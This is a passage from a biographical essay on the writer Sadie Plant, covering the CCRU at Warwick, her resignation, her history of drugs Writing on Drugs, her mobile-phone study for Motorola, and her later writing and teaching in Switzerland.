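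Plant resigned before anyone had completed the procedure for establishing the CCRU. "Officially, you would then have to say that CCRU didn't ever exist," Benjamin said. But students met for seminars in a room about fifty metres down the corridor from his, with "CCRU" on the door.

The members turned this into a legend. They said the official position was that the CCRU "does not, has not, and will never exist", and claimed that Warwick had closed it because its work embarrassed the philosophers. Urbanomic, which publishes the group's writings, also blames the closure on the department's reaction. Benjamin dismissed the idea, saying "There is no conspiracy, it's so pedestrian."

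He was probably right that the unit could have been left without official status without any conspiracy, but his explanation doesn't cover the university's decision to wind it down after Plant resigned. Land was willing to direct the unit and it still had students, so the university could have carried on with the application. It's also odd that the paperwork was unfinished after seventeen months, and neither side explains the delay.

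The lack of status harmed the students, because philosophers went on judging their work as philosophy. One member of the department challenged Suzanne Livingston's doctoral research by asking what neurology had to do with capitalism. Mackay recalls that Fisher had to defend his project, which put *Toy Story* next to Baudrillard, at one review meeting after another. Fisher complained to Reynolds that the university wouldn't let people follow an idea across disciplines, "because who would mark it?" The complaint is fair, but an examiner could fairly ask the same question, which a centre with its own standards committee might have answered.

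### The resignation

Plant left Warwick in March 1997. Turner, in a profile published that October, and Reynolds both give that month. Short biographies, including Tate's, give only the year. Some online sources say late 1996, but no witness from the time supports that date. She had been at Warwick for about a year and a half, and her fellowship had another four and a half years to run. She told Reynolds that when she went to see the vice-chancellor, he said he didn't believe it, because "Germaine Greer pulled this on us as well". Greer had taught English at Warwick before leaving to write *The Female Eunuch*.

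According to Treneman, she left to be a writer, and *Zeros + Ones* came out that autumn. She told Reynolds that she had never really wanted to be an academic and had just fallen into it. She was already close to quitting before Warwick made its offer, which supports her account.

Administration was another reason she left, or at least it irritated her. Plant mentioned having to find external examiners for students who worked across several disciplines. She said she would have liked to do away with such requirements, "but it's not so easy". Mackay remembers people in the department grumbling about why she was there at all, and thought that she felt unwelcome and saw no reason to put up with it. This is a student's impression from more than twenty years later, but it agrees with what Stivale saw in 1994 and with Benjamin's remark about mixed feelings.

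She also told Reynolds that she was uncomfortable as a guru, which fits her comment to Treneman that singling out individuals as heroes was "a thing of the past". But the students had reorganised their lives around her. Eshun thought the CCRU's later insistence on collectivity was partly a way to cope with "this harsh feeling of abandonment" by someone they had admired and planned three or four years around. Her discomfort was understandable, but leaving so early also deprived the students of the centre that might have protected their degrees.

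Her wish to write and her weak attachment to universities are the best supported of these reasons, and would probably have led her to leave Warwick eventually. The trouble with the department and the unfinished centre help to explain why she left when she did. She had stayed in academia for the centre, and after a year and a half she still didn't have it.

### After Plant

Land became director for what Reynolds calls the unit's final year of official existence. The members tried to recruit postgraduates from mathematics and the sciences, with little success. In October 1997 they held their next conference, Virotechnics, at a media centre in Wolverhampton instead of on campus. They told Reynolds that the department had hastily scheduled a seminar for the same time, where Land was to explain the direction of their research, and that he effectively had to resign to attend the conference. Land's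 work also didn't count as philosophy when Warwick periodically assessed what each department published, so it earned the department nothing. By 1998 the group was working from an office above the Body Shop in Leamington Spa.

By then the group had turned to numbers. One technique was digital reduction, which means adding up a number's digits until only one is left, so that 1998 becomes 27 and then 9. Another used triangular numbers, the running totals 1, 3, 6 and 10 that come from adding 1, 2, 3 and 4. The members combined these in a spiral diagram that they attributed to a "Professor Barker", who seemed to Reynolds to be an imaginary mentor. Land considered this work more rigorous than philosophical prose. But digital reduction works on any number, and the result depends on counting in tens, so a pattern among the results isn't evidence of anything outside the arithmetic.

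Plant told Reynolds that she couldn't really go along with the number mysticism, partly because she disliked finding herself "in the role of the sensible, conservative one". This was probably not why she resigned, since Mackay places the most extreme phase shortly before Land left, well after Plant had gone. But it helps explain why she didn't go back to the group, which resented her for leaving early. Eshun described the two leaders to Reynolds, calling Land "hermetic" and in need of acolytes, and Plant a "total communicator".

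Most of what readers now know as the CCRU's work dates from after her departure. The group's own list of its activities gives this order:

- February 1996: Afro-Futures
- May 1996: Virtual Futures 96
- Winter 1997: first issue of the journal *Abstract Culture*
- March 1997: Plant resigns (not on the group's list)
- Summer 1997: second issue
- October 1997: Virotechnics
- Winter 1998: third issue
- February–March 1999: *Syzygy*, a London exhibition
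- Spring 1999: *Digital Hyperstition*, a special issue

The last two belong to the phase when the group became known. *Syzygy*, which the CCRU produced with the art collective 0rphan drift, describes a calendar system based on five numerical "avatars". Hyperstition, a word O'Sullivan credits to Land, means a fiction that makes itself real. The CCRU's example was cyberspace, which William Gibson invented for his novels and people then built and used. Hyperstition applies positive feedback to stories, so the later group kept an idea from "Cyberpositive" even after one of its authors had left.

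The CCRU did not change neatly from a feminist group into a boys' club after Plant left, though some people now describe it that way. Mackay jokes that Switch, the group that came with Plant, was "more of a boy band", and the first issue of the CCRU's journal, *Abstract Culture*, opened with Land's "Meltdown". "Amphibious Maidens", an essay by Livingston, Luciana Parisi and Anna Greenspan, appeared in the third issue, about a year after Plant had left. Peter Heft discusses the boys' club view in the introduction to the journal's 2024 reissue and cites Nicholas Blincoe, a former Warwick student, who remembers the CCRU as more feminist and queer than its reputation. Blincoe was not one of the unit's students, because he finished his doctorate in 1993, two years before it began.

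## What has she done since leaving Warwick, and where does she stand now?

While the CCRU was working on its number systems, Plant was writing a history of drugs. The subject wasn't new to her. "Cyberpositive" had begun as a talk at a drug symposium, and her biography on the website of the electronic art symposium ISEA mentions a 1994 paper called "Women, Drugs and Intelligent Machines". In *Writing on Drugs* (1999), she treats drugs much as she had treated computers, as things that change people who think they are only using them.

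Psychoactive drugs alter perception, mood and behaviour, and Plant claims that they also alter economies, legal systems and armies. "When drugs change their users," she writes, "they change everything." She draws on Thomas De Quincey, who wrote in *Confessions of an English Opium-Eater* (1821) that the opium, not the man who ate it, was the hero of the tale. Plant takes this almost literally, and credits opium with "powers and an agency of its own".

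### Opium, from the poets to the police

Until the late 1860s, people in Britain could buy opium without restriction. Mothers kept babies quiet with it, and mill workers used it to sleep at night and get through the day. Plant suggests it suited a country where factories and railways had sped everything up. De Quincey wanted relief from this "eternal hurry" and found that opium slowed the world down and brought back childhood scenes in his dreams. Coleridge said he fell asleep after a dose, dreamed two or three hundred lines of "Kubla Khan", and was writing them down when a visitor from Porlock interrupted him.

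Most of the evidence here is what writers said about themselves. Coleridge described the dream in a preface published nearly twenty years after he wrote the poem. Plant admits that the drug's influence on many Romantic writers "is difficult to isolate" from their other concerns.

The influence is easier to trace in medicine. A chemist extracted morphine from opium in 1804. Morphine made the hypodermic syringe popular after the 1850s, and doctors were soon injecting it to treat opium addiction. Bayer marketed heroin, a morphine derivative, as a nonaddictive substitute for morphine. Sigmund Freud prescribed cocaine for a friend's morphine addiction, and John Pemberton, the morphine-addicted doctor who invented Coca-Cola, recommended coca for the same purpose.

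The trade with China is the strongest part of the case. For much of the 18th century, British merchants paid for Chinese tea and silk in silver. When the Mogul Empire fell, the British took over its opium fields in India and had something to sell in return. China had banned the non-medical sale of opium in 1729. By Plant's figures, 13 tons went from India to China that year, and 2,558 tons in 1839. The East India Company avoided smuggling the drug itself by selling it in India to smaller firms, which smuggled it to Lintin, where Chinese officials took a share. A British inquiry criticised the company but tolerated the trade, which was worth over two million pounds and, Plant says, covered half the annual cost of the Crown and the civil service.

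In 1839 an imperial edict permanently banned opium imports, and Chinese officials seized cargoes. The merchant William Jardine pressed the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, to use force, and Britain sent warships. British opium imports doubled in the ten years after the war.

Plant's account of what this did to China recalls the cybernetics of her earlier essays. Drawing on Braudel again, she describes the empire as a system that officials kept in balance by closing mines once they had enough metal and by supervising the markets. This is negative feedback, and a drug that creates its own demand was well suited to breaking it. She and Land had welcomed runaway processes of this kind in "Cyberpositive", but here she lists the damage one of them did, including two wars, the loss of Hong Kong, and poverty that drove waves of Chinese workers abroad.

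The emigrants took opium smoking with them, and white workers who resented their competition campaigned against it. San Francisco banned opium smoking in 1875. In 1909 the United States brought thirteen nations to Shanghai to discuss the trade, and in 1912 a convention at The Hague extended the plan for international control to cocaine. The American Harrison Narcotic Act of 1914 was formally a tax. Doctors and pharmacists bought licences, and an unlicensed user was guilty of tax evasion. Many members of Congress voted for it as a tax, but officials made licences hard to get and easy to lose, so the act worked as a ban. By the mid-1920s America had hundreds of thousands of heroin addicts, and a black market supplied them.

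Plant calls the Shanghai conference "simply an American attempt to remove the competition", since the United States was one of the few leading powers that earned almost nothing from opium. "Simply" is too strong because, by her own account, an American commission had found opium use in the Philippines out of control, and China badly wanted help with a trade it couldn't stop alone.

Opium caused part of this, because it made buyers come back whatever the price or penalty. No merchant had to plan that, and even the threat of death by strangling did not end the Chinese trade. But Palmerston sent the ships, and he could have decided not to. Plant also overstates opium's place in the history of commerce when she calls it "the first story of runaway success", since she herself describes tobacco's earlier success. In 1622 James I raised the tax on tobacco by some 4,000 per cent, but smokers kept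 buying it, and Virginians later used it as money.

### Coca-Cola, Freud and the reviewers

Plant's boldest claims are about cocaine. Coca-Cola went on sale in 1886, and each bottle once contained the equivalent of a small line of the drug. In 1902 the company quietly switched to coca leaves without the cocaine, and customers barely noticed. Plant argues that advertising took the drug's place, and that Coca-Cola became the first addictive commodity "to contain no addictive substance". She overlooks the caffeine, which she had mentioned a page earlier. But the company did find that it could remove the ingredient that had made its name and keep its customers. The washing powder in her article on the Situationists works on the same principle.

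She also thinks that cocaine helped to create psychoanalysis. In her account, Freud took it for low spirits, praised it in print in 1884, and later needed a replacement, which he found in talking. His letters and papers show his enthusiasm for the drug, but the idea that talking replaced it is a guess. Psychoanalysis owed at least as much to his work on hysteria with Josef Breuer, whose patient had discovered the benefits of talking independently of Freud's cocaine use.

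Reviewers mostly liked the book but disagreed about which parts worked. Charles Shaar Murray, in The Independent's *High times and low blows from an unwinnable war*, thought Plant was at her best on drugs, politics and commerce. The Times' *Moral Of The Story* (1999) preferred the chapters that discuss writers' highs alongside brain chemistry. McQuillan also valued her attention to the physical body, which theorists tend to neglect.

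Salon's *Writing high* (2000) made the most serious objection, that Plant describes modern culture as at war with the drugs "that kicked it into life" but never explains how they did so. She also describes how Enlightenment doctors and states suppressed the older drug cultures, which seems to count against her claim. The reviewer concluded that drugs affect modern individuals far more than modern societies. That is a reasonable reply to what Plant says about poems and about LSD in the sixties, but it doesn't easily account for the Opium Wars, because the trade in a drug can change a society even where the experience of taking it doesn't.

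Salon also wished that she had said whether drugs should be legal. According to Kunsthalle Bern's summary, she thinks drugs have influenced Western culture so much that a war on them is absurd. This argument is weak, because something can shape a culture and still be worth suppressing. Her better argument is the record of failed bans on tobacco, opium and alcohol.

A later Irish Times column, *Writing On Drugs by Sadie Plant (1999)*, picks out Plant's suggestion that women "have a pre-existing sympathy for the worlds their male counterparts explore on drugs", which connects the book to her feminism. Paasonen's complaint about *Zeros + Ones* also applies here, since Plant again treats women as having a shared nature.

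### A report for Motorola

*Time* named Plant one of its "People to Watch" in the winter of 2000–2001, but some of her old readers had already lost track of her. In *From the Stone Age to the Phone Age*, Armitage (2001) forwarded a Motorola press release to the nettime mailing list that November because he and the critic Mark Dery had been wondering where she was. She had been travelling round the world watching people use mobile phones.

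Motorola, the American phone maker, commissioned *On the Mobile* (2001) to find out how people were "exploiting the mobile telephone revolution" and to inspire its staff. Plant worked in Tokyo, Beijing, Hong Kong, Bangkok, Peshawar, Dubai, Chicago, London and Birmingham. In her introduction, she refers to "eight major locations" but lists these nine. She interviewed individuals and small groups, including schoolchildren, manual workers and professionals, and corresponded by email with people in Europe, Africa and South America. She took notes and photographs in streets, markets, restaurants, airports and trains. She discussed emerging themes with some of the groups so that interviewees could help interpret the results.

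This was a sensible way to explore a new subject, but it couldn't show how common anything was. Plant acknowledged that the cities were "by no means representative" of their regions, and called some of her conclusions "informed speculation". Discussing early findings with the people being studied also risks leading them to describe themselves in the researcher's terms.

Her best material is about how people use their bodies on the phone. In an extract reproduced in *Mobile phone body language* (Ito, 2003), she distinguishes two postures. In the "speakeasy", a caller holds their head up and ignores the surroundings. In the "spacemaker", the caller bows their head, turns towards a wall or walks in circles to create a private space. Several times in Hong Kong she saw people on mobiles turn towards an unused telephone kiosk. Joichi Ito, an internet entrepreneur, applied the distinction to himself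 and decided that he was usually a spacemaker, but that it depended on where he was. That is a good reason to treat the postures as behaviour that varies with place rather than as types of person. The press release instead divided phone users into six types and compared them to birds, from owls who made only necessary calls to starlings who pushed through crowds talking loudly.

The findings about men and women should also be interpreted with care. According to Gizmodo's *The social effects of cellphones*, 32 per cent of men in London sitting with a woman in a public place such as a bar had their phone on display, compared with 10 per cent of the women. Motorola's release described men showing off their phones "almost like a mating ritual". But when two women sat together, both had their phones out 38 per cent of the time. Women were evidently willing to display their phones but did so less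 in front of men, which the mating theory doesn't explain.

Motorola's funding is another reason for caution. In *Re: biology and technology*, Horvath (2002) dismissed an article of Plant's as "a puff piece for Motorola" and complained that she had left out evidence of harm to users' coordination, though most of the post is about cancer and phone radiation, a separate issue. The general suspicion is fair, but there is no sign that the company made Plant falsify anything, and some of her findings were unflattering, such as that many people kept a secret second phone for affairs or shady deals. Motorola more likely influenced the questions. A company that asks how people are "exploiting" a revolution has already assumed that there is one and that people benefit from it. The findings in its press release don't cover cost, surveillance or health.

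Plant, a former scholar of the Situationists, had spent years writing about how businesses absorb their critics before she helped a company's consumer research department. The commission marked little change in her views, though, because she had already told Fuller that she didn't much mind who made money from technology as long as they didn't control it.

Some of the report has dated, such as its claim that teenagers rang doorbells with their thumbs and its description of callers resting a finger along the aerial. Plant's observations that people use phones to make private space in public, and that a phone was often someone's main way onto the Internet, have lasted much better. Mobiles went on to reach hundreds of millions of people who had never had a landline, so the confidence about access that Paasonen had criticised turned out to be partly right, although billions of people were still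 offline decades later.

She kept studying mobile phones for several years. In 2003, the journal *ephemera* published "Mobile Mutations", Chris Land's interview with her. In her ISEA Belfast paper, *Mobiles as Mobilising Tools*, Plant (2009) turned to political activists, small traders and people caught up in war. Within two years, protesters in Tunisia and Egypt were using phones to organise and to film the police.

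### Concrete, crowds and a telephone box

Since then Plant has mostly written shorter pieces, many of them for artists and galleries. Monoskop lists "Critical Gestures", which Tate published online in 2008, and "Between Shit and Architecture", her contribution to a 2016 Viennese publication on concrete. Urbanomic also mentions a short project about concrete and a "quasi-fictional book" in progress. She has written for the artists Susan Morris and Bea Schlingelhoff, and she translates from German. Her translations include Nicolai and Wenzel's *Labyrinth* (2013), according to the Berlin festival CTM. In 2014 she spoke at CTM on a panel about the future of cyberfeminism.

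From May to October 2023 she was a guest of Kunsthalle Bern, which described her as "more of a writer in passing than an artist in residence". It asked her to respond to its exhibitions on a blog and put out printed excerpts for visitors.

She also wrote an essay, "The Demos and the Demos", for the book that accompanied the 36th Ljubljana Biennale of Graphic Arts in 2025, *The Oracle: On Fantasy and Freedom*. The title puns on demonstrations and the Greek word for the people. According to the biennale's website, Plant argues that demonstrations have been crucial in winning political rights, especially for marginalised groups, even though they are unpredictable and nobody can measure their effect. Her example is the 1990 protest against the poll tax, a flat local charge on British adults. She values the protest partly because it had no clear leaders.

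The example is a good one, since the government announced the end of the tax the following year. But the effect is hard to measure, because millions of people were also refusing to pay. Plant still likes things that organise themselves from below, as she did in the 1990s. She once preferred tinkering to politics, though, and this essay centres on people who decide to go out and protest.

Plant's newest book, *Comment lire a bookshelf in einem Buch* (Spector Books, 2025), began in a disused telephone box on a platform at Biel/Bienne station. She filled the box with lost, donated and abandoned books, stacked so that the titles on their spines made 20 short poems. Mobile phones, which she had studied for Motorola, had made the box redundant. The book pairs photographs of the stacks with her own text. Its title, "how to read a bookshelf in a book", mixes French, English and German, which suits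 an English writer living in a bilingual Swiss town. (Monoskop dates the book to 2023, but the publisher gives August 2025.) Making new sentences out of other people's titles is close to the Situationists' détournement.

### Back in the classroom

Plant gave up her university research post but later went back to teaching, in art schools. By 2009 she was an occasional tutor at the Birmingham Institute of Art and Design. She moved to Biel/Bienne in 2012, and she has taught on the undergraduate fine art course at the Zurich University of the Arts. Short biographies often end her academic career in 1997. According to Monoskop, she left academia that year to write, but its entry is out of date and still lists her as living in Birmingham.

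She now teaches on the master's programme in Contemporary Arts Practice at the Bern University of the Arts. Spector Books confirmed the post in August 2025, and the Ljubljana biennale identified the programme the same year.

### Is she forgotten?

The Irish Times column, written after Mark Fisher's death in 2017, describes Plant as a once-praised writer who has "fallen into obscurity" since about 2000. She hasn't published another book on the scale of her first three, and her fame has never returned to its 1997 level. Publishers brought out *Zeros + Ones* in German, Spanish and Dutch within a year, and in Portuguese and Danish by 2001. After the Danish edition of *Writing on Drugs* in 2003, new translations of her books almost stopped.

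Editions of her books have started to appear again, at least in Italy. Luiss University Press published *Zeros + Ones* there in 2021 with an essay by Reynolds, and NERO published *Writing on Drugs* in 2024. The Italian title, *Scritti sulla/sotto droga*, makes both meanings of the English one explicit, writing about drugs and writing under their influence. Together with Lê's 2022 article and the Spanish collection of her essays, these editions suggest a modest revival, mainly among readers of theory and people in the art world. But two Italian editions are weak evidence of how many people read her.

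Accelerationism has brought her some of these readers. Mackay and Avanessian reprinted "Cyberpositive" in their 2014 anthology *#Accelerate*, and Slovenian and Spanish translations of the essay followed from 2016. But because she wrote it with Land, the essay tends to lead readers to him. Noys, the critic who coined the modern use of "accelerationism", discusses Land and Fisher in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) but doesn't mention Plant. He thinks the left-wing version has faded and the name survives mainly among violent racists and in "effective accelerationism", a corporate current that borrows from Land and wants unregulated development of artificial intelligence.

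None of this is evidence of what Plant thinks about artificial intelligence today. "Cyberpositive" is more than thirty years old, her thinking had diverged from Land's before the end of the 1990s, and her 2025 essay is about street crowds.
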